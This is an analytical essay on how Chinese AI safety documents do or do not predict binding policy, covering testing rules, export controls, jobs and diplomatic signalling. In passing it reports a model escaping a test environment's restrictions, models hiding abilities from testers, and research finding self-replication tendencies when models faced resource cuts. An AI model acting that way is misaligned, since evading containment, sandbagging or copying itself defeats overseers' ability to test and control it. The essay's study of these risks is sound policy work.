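China's AI rules require security assessments, but mainly of services that can sway public opinion, and the tests chiefly cover training data and a model's answers to a bank of questions. Such questions can catch a chatbot that explains how to hack a network, but are unlikely to catch a model that hides its abilities from testers, because that behaviour may appear only when the model has a long task, access to tools and a reason to deceive. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security still focused on current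 harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

The 2023 rule on generative AI exempts models that are not offered to the public, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally for months without a security assessment. Loss of control could begin during that period.

In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment run by the British AI Security Institute. Chinese rules had not required Moonshot to check for this ability before releasing the model.

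The rules on research ethics come closest to an exception. Under the 2023 measures, outside experts must conduct a second review of projects that develop highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. This duty is about autonomy itself, but the experts review a research plan, and the measures do not prescribe tests of what the finished system can do.

Immature testing methods are one reason for the gap. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that AI is harder to test for safety than ordinary networks and data, and that traditional management methods suit it poorly. Sheehan and Singer also call the measurement of AI risks a relatively immature field, in China and elsewhere. Officials who helped prepare version 3.0 described China's progress differently. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that China had built a system combining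 companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators (央广网). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre said that regular professional testing is still missing, which fits the published rules better.

### Promises from laboratories and companies

The most detailed Chinese proposals for testing dangerous capabilities come from outside TC260. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It sets "red lines", which are levels of danger that a model must not cross, and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Developers can put a model into normal use if it is below the yellow lines. If it is between the yellow and red lines, they should add safeguards and restrict access, and if it crosses a red line, they should suspend development or deployment.

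*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, states that the laboratory "requires" tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release. The laboratory set this requirement for itself, and no other company has to follow it.

The laboratory has also tried to measure self-replication, one of the dangers in TC260's 2024 sentence. Its researchers put 21 language models in realistic situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a surge in a system's workload or a cut in the model's own computing resources. Concordia AI reported that more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The work gave regulators evidence that the danger could be tested, a year after TC260 had named it.

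In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed broader safety commitments through the industry alliance AIIA. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models' limits and support research on frontier safety. The commitments set no penalties and do not specify a level of danger at which a company must stop.

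The alliance's earlier pledge on recommendation algorithms is the obvious precedent. All its promises gained counterparts in binding law, but the CAC had asked for that work and had already written some of the duties into a rule. The 2024 promises on data and illegal content also have binding counterparts, though most of these predate the commitments. The promise to test for frontier risks still had no binding counterpart two years later.

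Some companies have begun to act voluntarily. The home page of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* lists reports from autumn 2026 on a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance. Such steps make a binding rule less urgent, but also easier to write, because officials can copy what leading companies already do.

### Have the warnings climbed towards law?

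On a hopeful reading, warnings start in technical papers, move into leaders' speeches and finally become rules. The dates seem to support this. TC260 described uncontrollable AI in September 2024. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, said at Davos that nobody can step on the accelerator without a working brake (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*). The principle of preventing loss of control followed in September 2025, and the guidelines on agents came out in May 2026. In July Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, and in November the party journal Qiushi warned of a threat to human survival. Version 3.0 also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under control.

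Earlier texts make it look less as if the idea rose from technical experts to the leadership. Version 1.0 opens by stating that TC260 wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October 2023 and which already called for AI to remain under human control. The same wording appears in an ethics code that the science ministry's expert committee published in September 2021, along with a right for people to suspend an AI system at any time. So the general principle had reached the leadership before TC260 wrote its first framework, and TC260's experts were partly adding detail to a slogan that came from above.

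A reader could have taken the 2021 code as a forecast that within five years a binding rule would require AI systems in general to remain under human control and give people the right to stop them. By September 2026, more senior speakers had made the principle more prominent by repeating it, but there was still no such rule.

The less hopeful reading is that binding duties follow the CAC's established interests, whatever the frameworks warn about. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns. The results of the 2024 recommendations fit this reading well. The measures that became binding, wholly or in part, covered labels, ethics, data and cybersecurity incidents. The proposal to register powerful models for their capacity alone was not adopted.

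This reading has limits, because 27 months is a short time. The facial recognition rule took 47 months from a draft standard, and a five-year deadline for the warning in version 1.0 would not expire until September 2029. Public anger over Zao and the treatment of delivery workers also helped produce earlier rules, whereas China has not had a domestic scandal over an AI that escaped control. A serious accident with an agent could shorten the wait considerably.

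On the evidence so far, warnings about loss of control seem to influence ministries, but mainly after officials have turned them into familiar security problems such as excessive permissions, missing logs and slow incident reports. The best guess is therefore that a future rule on agents will impose duties on those subjects and require human approval for important actions. The first version is less likely to include tests for self-replication or deception.

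Binding duties could come through standards instead. TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). If one of these or a later standard includes tests for dangerous capabilities, provincial regulators could ask for the results when a company files its chatbot, as they already do with content tests. Companies would then have a duty in practice without a new rule. That duty would still not cover models that developers keep for their own use, unless the CAC also narrowed its 2023 exemption.

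## Do the documents foresee priorities such as growth, jobs and exports?

Besides issuing ministry rules and standards on AI, the Chinese government funds computing centres, sets targets for industry, campaigns for factories to adopt the technology, and decides which Chinese inventions may be exported. Many of the texts behind this work instruct officials and don't bind companies, so for these priorities a forecast counts as a hit if an official commitment matched it.

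### Control when confident, growth when worried

In July 2025 Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer offered an explanation of why these priorities change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that policy swings with two things leaders watch, which are the standing of Chinese AI against America's and the health of the economy. When leaders feel technologically vulnerable, they loosen the rules and treat AI as a source of growth. When they feel strong, they tighten control. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

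| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy | Leading agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules | Science ministry |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America, or ahead in some fields | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first AI rules | CAC |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Looser rules | CAC and the planning agency |
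| Since early 2025 | Near the front again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Unsettled | Unclear |

During the crackdown, regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. At the time, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed that strict rules would not hold the industry back. The mood changed in late 2022. America restricted exports of advanced chips in October, ChatGPT appeared in November, and people in several cities protested against the pandemic lockdowns. By June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. The CAC softened its generative AI rule, the government put off the AI law, and the number of generative AI services completing the CAC's filing rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

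If this account is right, a paper written in one period can mislead readers about the next. Someone who read official praise for "collaborative governance" in 2019 would not have expected the crackdown. Tencent argued for patient regulation of synthetic media in May 2020, just as the state was becoming less tolerant of companies like Tencent. A reader in 2022 could easily have made the opposite mistake, taking the crackdown as permanent and expecting the CAC to enforce something like its strict April 2023 draft. Timing may also partly explain why the Central Committee's December 2020 outline predicted policy well, because the CAC issued both of the rules the outline foreshadowed before ChatGPT ended the period.

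The cycle is easier to see afterwards than to use for prediction. It rests on only three changes of direction, and Singer and Sheehan dated the periods after they knew what had happened. Some events also fit it badly. The crackdown began in a year of 2.3% growth, and the CAC's punishments of Toutiao fell in the period of few rules. Since 2025 the two conditions have conflicted, because AI companies are strong but the economy is weak, and Singer and Sheehan think this makes Beijing harder to predict than before. They wrote on 17 July 2025 that if the economy improved, China "may feel better positioned to impose more control measures", but they gave no date or list of measures, so the forecast cannot be scored.

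### Jobs

In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen people who inform Chinese government and company policy to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second, almost level with misinformation, in early 2026. He calls the exercise very unscientific. Still, a forecaster who had polled these people in 2024 would have dismissed jobs, which became the topic of a State Council document two years later.

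Sheehan traces the change partly to events in Wuhan, where Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service in 2024. That June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A Baidu car then hit a pedestrian, and the complaints became a top topic on Chinese social media. Several influential advisers separately told Sheehan that the episode made officials take job losses seriously. He also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking and cancelling rides, but he could not confirm it.

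Official texts then became blunter about AI's effect on jobs. TC260's first framework, in September 2024, mentioned only that AI was changing "traditional views on employment". A year later, the second version warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". In late January 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised to issue documents on employment and AI.

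Sheehan wrote his essay about two months after that promise and ended it with a five-point summary of the likely response. On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council published its opinions on AI and employment, which set out 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) reproduces the full text.

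| Sheehan's forecast, spring 2026 | The opinions of October 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't scare people and don't become a welfare state." | Publicity to create a good climate for employment; existing unemployment insurance paid on time; wider pension and injury cover for gig workers; no new general cash benefit | Hit |
| "Make AI companies put some thought into labor impacts" and give the government information | Job-risk assessments when officials review certain AI projects; data shared between departments; no general duty on companies to report | Partial |
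| "On the margins, try to nudge the technology toward labor-intensive applications." | Resources steered towards uses that create jobs; AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous | Hit |
| "Build in some friction to layoffs" and force companies profiting from AI to support their workers | Companies encouraged to try a buffer period, with early notice and help in changing jobs | Partial |
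| "Encourage and provide resources for people to continue educating and retraining themselves" | New university courses, training for graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed, and public online classes | Hit |

Three hits and two partial hits is a good result, but the partial hit on layoffs matters most, because Sheehan wrote that this point "is doing a lot of the work" in his list. His evidence was a labour arbitration case that Beijing's employment bureau had publicised. The arbitrator ruled that a company could not dismiss someone just because AI could do the job, since adopting AI was the company's own choice and not an unforeseeable change. A Xinhua commentary endorsed this reasoning, but the General Office did not adopt it. Its opinions encourage companies to give notice and ask officials to protect existing rights to pay, rest and safe conditions. They do not ban AI layoffs nationally,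 though a company that makes them could still lose an arbitration case.

The wording about labour-intensive applications could also have misled a careless reader. Sheehan meant uses of AI that create work for many people. The General Office wants caution in industries that already employ many people, and it tells officials to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI's use there, as translated in Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

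Several of Sheehan's correct predictions were fairly easy to make. The State Council had already asked for employment risk assessments in August 2025, a national standard explaining how to do them followed a couple of months later, and state media had recommended retraining for months. Sheehan's list usefully gathered these scattered texts, but most of the information was already official. It also left out several of the 18 tasks. Four concern new jobs in the AI industry, through start-up funds, help for small companies and newly recognised occupations. Another adds AI to the state's contingency planning for mass unemployment, which is perhaps the strongest sign in the text that leaders are worried.

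The ministry's January promise was the best predictor that a document would appear. In the spring, Sheehan noted that "we have yet to see anything concrete emerge". A body more senior than the ministry issued the opinions just under nine months after the promise. The General Office told employment and planning departments to coordinate the work, which fits Sheehan's belief that top leaders chose the planning agency in the second half of 2023 to coordinate AI policy.

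### "AI Plus" and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The State Council's AI Plus opinion of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70% uptake of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, made AI Plus part of national policy for the rest of the decade.

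Official speeches gave the clearest notice of both. Premier Li Keqiang promoted "Smart Plus" in his 2019 report to the legislature, and Li Qiang announced AI Plus in his report of March 2024. The Central Economic Work Conference, the leadership's yearly meeting on the economy, adopted the slogan that December. The Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the new five-year plan called for full implementation of AI Plus, so the plan's main line on AI was public five months before the legislature voted.

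The earlier "Internet Plus" campaign, which AI Plus copies, was also a useful guide. A premier announced Internet Plus in a March 2015 report, and the State Council turned it into an opinion that July. A forecaster in March 2024 could have expected the same sequence for AI Plus, but would have misjudged the timing by assuming the same four-month gap, since AI Plus took 17 months. Even close observers could not see how soon the opinion would come. On 17 July 2025, Singer and Sheehan described AI Plus as "more like a policy meme" than a specific policy, because it did not divide tasks among ministries. That was correct at the time, but the State Council published its opinion less than six weeks later.

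Institute papers added little to this. The 2022 white paper by CAICT and JD.com focused mainly on media and shopping, whereas the State Council listed science and industry first. Almost every institute recommended wider use of AI, in both strict and loose years. Tencent did so as the crackdown began, and CAICT did so shortly before it ended. Because the advice rarely changed, it doesn't help predict when the state will act on it.

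Spending was a better sign of the state's priorities. Chinese governments set up an average of 238 public venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 AI plan directed money from this existing system towards AI. Local governments also acted on the AI Plus slogan before the central text was ready. Liaoning, a north-eastern province, set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027, and state-owned companies were already installing DeepSeek's models. Officials tend to compete to show that they are carrying out a leader's priority, so their budgets can show which slogans they take seriously.

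Official plans also contain numerical targets, which makes them easier to score than most forecasts. The 2017 plan set a target of more than 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. Xinhua puts the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion, three times that year's target and above the 2030 target. Part of the difference may come from what statisticians count as "core". The plan was right about the direction, but its figure was much too low. The AI Plus targets may be harder to check, because the State Council did not explain how to measure uptake.

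### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November, but they immediately required companies to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way, until the final list takes effect. Unlike the CAC's AI rules, this requirement was not published in draft first.

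The draft is narrower than news of "23 AI technologies" might suggest. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained its limits to two Xinhua reporters, 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Not covered |
| A website, app, programming interface or light version on a user's device | Not covered |
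| A new open-source release of a restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| A restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A restricted model installed locally overseas in other cases | Licence required |
| A prohibited technology, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Banned |

The other prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

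In the advisory paper *人工智能扩散框架* (May 2025), CCID, a think tank under the industry ministry, translated American controls on chips and model weights, hoping to help Chinese departments. The translators' note doesn't argue for Chinese controls. *Open-Source AI* (July 2025), a report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, promoted open-source cooperation and proposed ways to do it responsibly. It was a fair guide to the exemptions in the 2026 draft, but not to the controls.

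The closest advisory precursor to the draft came only five months earlier, in May 2026, when Chinese legal experts discussed regulating open-source AI at a roundtable. They proposed a simple filing for basic tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive models. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, described the roundtable as a hint of what the government might do. It also reported that the commerce ministry had discussed possible limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai over the previous month. On 21 July Pakistan Today's *China weighs tighter export curbs on AI and chips* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials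 were considering limits on models, data and chip designs.

On 13 August 2026, Cheung and Wang (2026) turned these hints into a forecast. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, they wrote that Beijing was "converging on a 'tiered governance' approach to open weight models", which anyone can download and run. They expected three tiers much like those of the roundtable. The forecast partly matched the October draft, which does have tiers and keeps some technology in the top tier at home. But the ministries sorted models mainly by their data, purpose and particular abilities, such as writing malicious code, rather than by how advanced they are in general. They also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, whereas Cheung and Wang had expected security reviews of frontier models.

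Four days later, Webster (2026) recalled in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had speculated about a forced end to open Chinese AI since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. "Yet the open releases have kept coming," he wrote. A fair count should include these earlier predictions, which the October draft did not bear out because it leaves most open releases alone.

The state's actions gave earlier and better evidence than advisers' writings that the export list might be extended. The list had included personalised recommendation technology since August 2020, when the American government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. By mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan were citing reports that provincial officials were screening DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its staff had handed in their passports. In April 2026 the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2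 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Each step restricted a different way for AI know-how to leave China, so extending the export list was a natural next step.

The cycle of control and growth explains the draft only in part. Confidence probably played a role, because a country restricts exports of technology that others want. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times pointed out that China now exports technology as well as importing it. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) similarly interprets the ministries' addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China believes it leads the world in them. Fear also played a role. Reuters' sources described deep official concern that Washington might use Mythos, an American model skilled at finding software flaws, against China. The economy had not recovered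 either, and Sheehan described anxiety about jobs and pay in the spring of 2026. The ministries seem to have tried to serve both control and growth by restricting the transfer of some technology while letting companies keep selling access to their models.

The ministries published earlier draft changes to the same list in December 2022 and January 2025, and both led to final versions. The first took a year and cut the list from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). The second, described in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, took about six months. Two cases are a small sample, but they are the best base rate available, and they suggest that the AI controls will probably become final between April and October 2027.

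## Do the documents show what the state believes or what it wants others to hear?

Chinese leaders and party media made some of their strongest statements on AI risk in 2026, while China and the United States were discussing joint "guardrails" for the technology. Such a statement may show what party leaders believe, or only what they want foreign governments to hear. It helps to ask what it would cost the state to contradict the statement, because a cheap promise is weak evidence of later conduct. Four signals from July to November differ a good deal on this point:

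| Signal | Issuer | Main readers | Cost of contradicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should always remain under human control, 17 July | Xi Jinping | Foreign delegates, then Chinese officials | High, but the line is easy to satisfy |
| Attacks on American calls to slow AI, September | Foreign ministry, Global Times, China Daily | Foreign governments and readers, and the Chinese public | Low |
| White paper on international AI cooperation, 31 October | A university school and a cooperation centre | Probably partners abroad | None |
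| AI could threaten human survival, 16 November | Qiushi, the Central Committee's journal of theory | Party officials | Moderate |

### Who spoke, and to whom

Xi gave his first keynote in the nine-year history of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The day before, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body aimed mainly at developing countries. No major Western democracy joined. Xi was therefore speaking to governments that China wanted to win over. The People's Daily website carried the full Chinese text of the speech the same day, so officials at home received it too.

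No Chinese official can safely argue against a line from Xi. But ministries can comply with his line on human control without doing anything new, because nobody has defined "human control" and no general rule requires it.

The October white paper on China's international cooperation was compiled by the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University and a centre for AI cooperation among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia. It is not a government white paper, and the state would lose nothing by ignoring its proposals. Its four principles are openness and mutual gain, AI that is secure and controllable, inclusiveness, and solidarity, which match the four proposals in Xi's July speech in the same order. Much of the rest describes projects abroad, such as farm machinery in Brazil and a Chinese weather-warning system that more than 40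 countries use.

The Qiushi essay appeared under the byline Qing Yuan (青原), with no post or institution listed. Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. The warning comes at the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, which first lists forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military AI. The essay's remedies mostly follow Xi's speech, which Qing Yuan calls the guide to action.

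Party leaders could drop this line without breaking a commitment, though they might have to explain the change to officials who read the journal for guidance. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

### What state media attacked

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. Chinese media reported some of these statements, but officials did not respond. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slowing down, or "pacing", in an essay. But he wrote that America could slow only as far as its lead over China allowed, and he asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation" (training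 one model on another's output).

Within days, a foreign ministry spokesperson called Amodei's essay "fearmongering" and the Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about what Amodei and others say about China and only lightly touched on slowing AI. The events of the summer support this finding, since the idea of slowing AI had drawn no official reply when it came without an attack on the party. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay may also have been harder to ignore.

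The Global Times did not dismiss the danger of AI. On 10 September, a Chinese website carried its report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in David Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Four days later, the newspaper quoted Chinese experts who said no winner of an AI race could escape its risks (Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). On 16 September, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

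Sheehan and Zhuang also looked beyond official reactions and found that much of the coverage in China's technology and business media reported what AI executives thought and described the different camps. Some sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In conversations, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly worried about the risks of the most advanced models and were interested in pacing as one response. Outsiders cannot check these private remarks, but the remarks are evidence against reading the September editorials as a rejection of any slowdown. Sheehan and Zhuang add that Chinese experts as a whole are not embracing the idea.

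Two weeks after their study appeared, Gao Wen, a senior adviser who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, came closer to outright rejection. He told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that regulation should aim to make systems trustworthy, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He did not announce a government position.

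### Evidence that the warnings are sincere

Some of the best evidence comes from texts for Chinese readers. In January 2026 the People's Daily printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a conversation between one of its commentators and the AI scientist Zeng Yi about why the world is watching superintelligence. In October the China Youth Daily's website reprinted an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect (张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*). Miailhe cited leading scientists' estimates of a 20% chance of catastrophe, called for a slower race, and urged China and the United States to agree on basic limits covering loss of control and misuse.

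Chinese editors can't print whatever they like about AI. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". Editors who publish talk of human extinction presumably expect officials to tolerate it, but officials can tolerate such talk without sharing the fear.

Warnings about human survival have also appeared in increasingly authoritative outlets. The general principle of human control, by contrast, had Xi's endorsement before TC260's experts wrote about it. After TC260 released its second AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the framework's principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By November 2026, the Central Committee's journal, Qiushi, had expressed the same concern.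 Sheehan called the Qiushi passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

Paul Triolo, who wrote about the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, calls Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking". An AI safety researcher at the conference joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". Triolo also points to a growing network of institutions that test advanced models, led on the technical side by Shanghai AI Laboratory. The network is better evidence of what the state believes than the speech is, because laboratories and staff cost money. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand companies' models before release, or that its results automatically affect regulators' decisions.

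### Evidence that the warnings are diplomatic

The timing and audiences fit a diplomatic purpose. Xi spoke the day after the new organisation was founded, and Qiushi published its essay three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. TC260 released Framework 3.0 two days after Amodei's essay and shortly before a Trump–Xi summit planned for 24 September. Work on the 48-page framework must have begun before Amodei's essay appeared, but TC260 or the CAC could have chosen the release date.

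Warnings also help China to influence global rules. Qing Yuan argues in an essay that risks cross borders, so countries need shared governance, and names the United Nations and the new Shanghai organisation as places to arrange it. In the same essay, Qing Yuan condemns unnamed countries for export controls and for forming small clubs outside the UN. Warning of a danger to all humanity gives China a good argument against American chip controls, whether or not the writer is worried about that danger.

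Alvin Graylin wrote about the same conference as Triolo but was much less hopeful about Chinese priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to gain little support, and sees better prospects for joint work against criminals who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Graylin also describes a sceptical view that Beijing gives up little in each of its offers while asking Washington for something valuable, such as taking companies off sanctions lists.

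Some of the worry inside the state is about a different danger, a rival's AI tools. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. In a Straits Times column on the episode, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue agents.

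The two explanations are compatible, since leaders can believe in a danger and also use it in negotiations. The evidence for belief is fairly good, because similar warnings appear in Chinese in controlled media, where diplomats have no need to impress readers. There is much less evidence that the state would accept a disadvantage because of that belief. In 2024, Sheehan wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition. Two years later, China still had no general requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities, the kind of rule that would have slowed its own companies.

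### A comparison that tried to filter out diplomacy

Some researchers deal with this problem by excluding texts written for foreigners. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024, including laws, policies and company papers. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line, sorted passages by risk or type of governance, and graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. On risks, they found at least moderate overlap in every major category except privacy. Overlap was strong, for example, on the need for users to know how AI systems work.

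They left out international declarations, think-tank reports and court decisions to focus on "authentic domestic policy positions" that each country explains to its own people. This is a good reason to exclude declarations, but it fits think-tank reports less well, because think tanks such as CAICT write many of their papers for Chinese companies and officials. The better reason to exclude think-tank reports is that their writers do not speak for the state.

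Siddiqui and colleagues also made an exception for two expert drafts of an AI law because they might matter for national policy. By their own standard, the drafts were weaker evidence than many of the texts they kept. They kept company papers too, reasoning that companies influence policy and apply the rules, but the same could be said of CAICT.

A rule that counts only texts written for domestic readers would exclude the October white paper and probably Xi's speech, which he gave to an international audience. Excluding the speech would be a mistake for anyone trying to predict policy, because Chinese officials treat Xi's words as instructions wherever he speaks. The Qiushi essay was written for domestic readers, but it is not official policy. It is better to select texts by who issued them and whether officials must follow them than by audience alone.

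The comparison also measures which concerns governments share, not whether they would accept limits. Two governments can both worry about unreliable AI and still refuse to let foreigners inspect their laboratories.

### Common reading errors

The October white paper shows how easily readers can mistake an institute's paper for government policy. Science and Technology Daily's *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released* (2026) introduces the white paper's main idea as "China's principle on developing AI" and names the compilers only in the last paragraph. The mistake is easier to make because one of the 24 co-compilers belongs to the planning agency. It matters little for the four principles, which Xi had already announced, but it could lead a reader to treat the compilers' own proposals as Chinese offers to foreign governments.

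Official English versions can also mislead. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *China x AI Reference list* that these versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in meaningful ways, and recommend Mokry's 2022 study of such differences in foreign policy statements. For example, the English text of TC260's first framework states the danger of AI seizing control more firmly than the Chinese does. Someone who relied on the English would overestimate the committee's alarm in 2024 and then underestimate how much stronger its language became in the next two versions. The difference could be a deliberate attempt to give foreigners a firmer warning, or a translator may simply have wanted a smoother sentence.

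Unofficial translations can also mislead. Many English readers know the Qiushi passage as a warning about an "intelligence explosion", the technical term for AI that improves itself faster and faster. The usual Chinese translation of that term is 智能爆炸, but Qing Yuan wrote 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The passage clearly warns about human survival on either reading, but it is weaker evidence than the English version suggests that party theorists have adopted the idea of runaway self-improvement.

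The word 安全 (*anquan*) causes the most trouble because it means both "safety" and "security". Siddiqui and colleagues call TC260-003, the technical document on generative AI, an "AI safety standard". Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues translate the title of the national standard that grew out of it as "basic security requirements". A reader who sees only "safety" might expect tests for dangerous capabilities, but the standard's tests are mainly for illegal or harmful content.

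Reading 安全 only as "security" is also a mistake, because the word can mean "safety" too. Qing Yuan uses it both for the threat to human survival and in the phrase "national security", a concept that the essay accuses some countries of stretching. Triolo says that in China the word has more often meant public safety and social stability, but that this is beginning to change. Science and Technology Daily translates Xi's slogan 安全可控 as "secure and controllable", while Kristy Loke translates it as "safety, security, and controllability". When 安全 appears alone, readers can reliably tell what it means only from the dangers or duties listed around it.

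### Which signals help to predict talks on AI limits

China has often agreed to general principles on AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN in 2024, and reached an understanding with the United States that AI should not control decisions on nuclear weapons. It did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, though. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to cooperate on AI guardrails. None of these texts limited how capable a model may be or how a company may train it.

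Xi's July remark on human control helps predict agreement on principles, especially for weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Xi's remark gave reason to expect this, though the nuclear understanding had already pointed the same way. The remark does not help predict whether China would accept a cap on training, because officials can call almost any development plan compatible with human control.

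The advice in the Qiushi essay is more useful than its warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. He also wants each state to choose its own way of governing AI rather than follow a single template. This suggests that Chinese negotiators would resist uniform inspections and raise American export controls early in the talks. The sentence on survival makes it somewhat more likely that they will agree to discuss loss of control, but the essay does not call for slower development.

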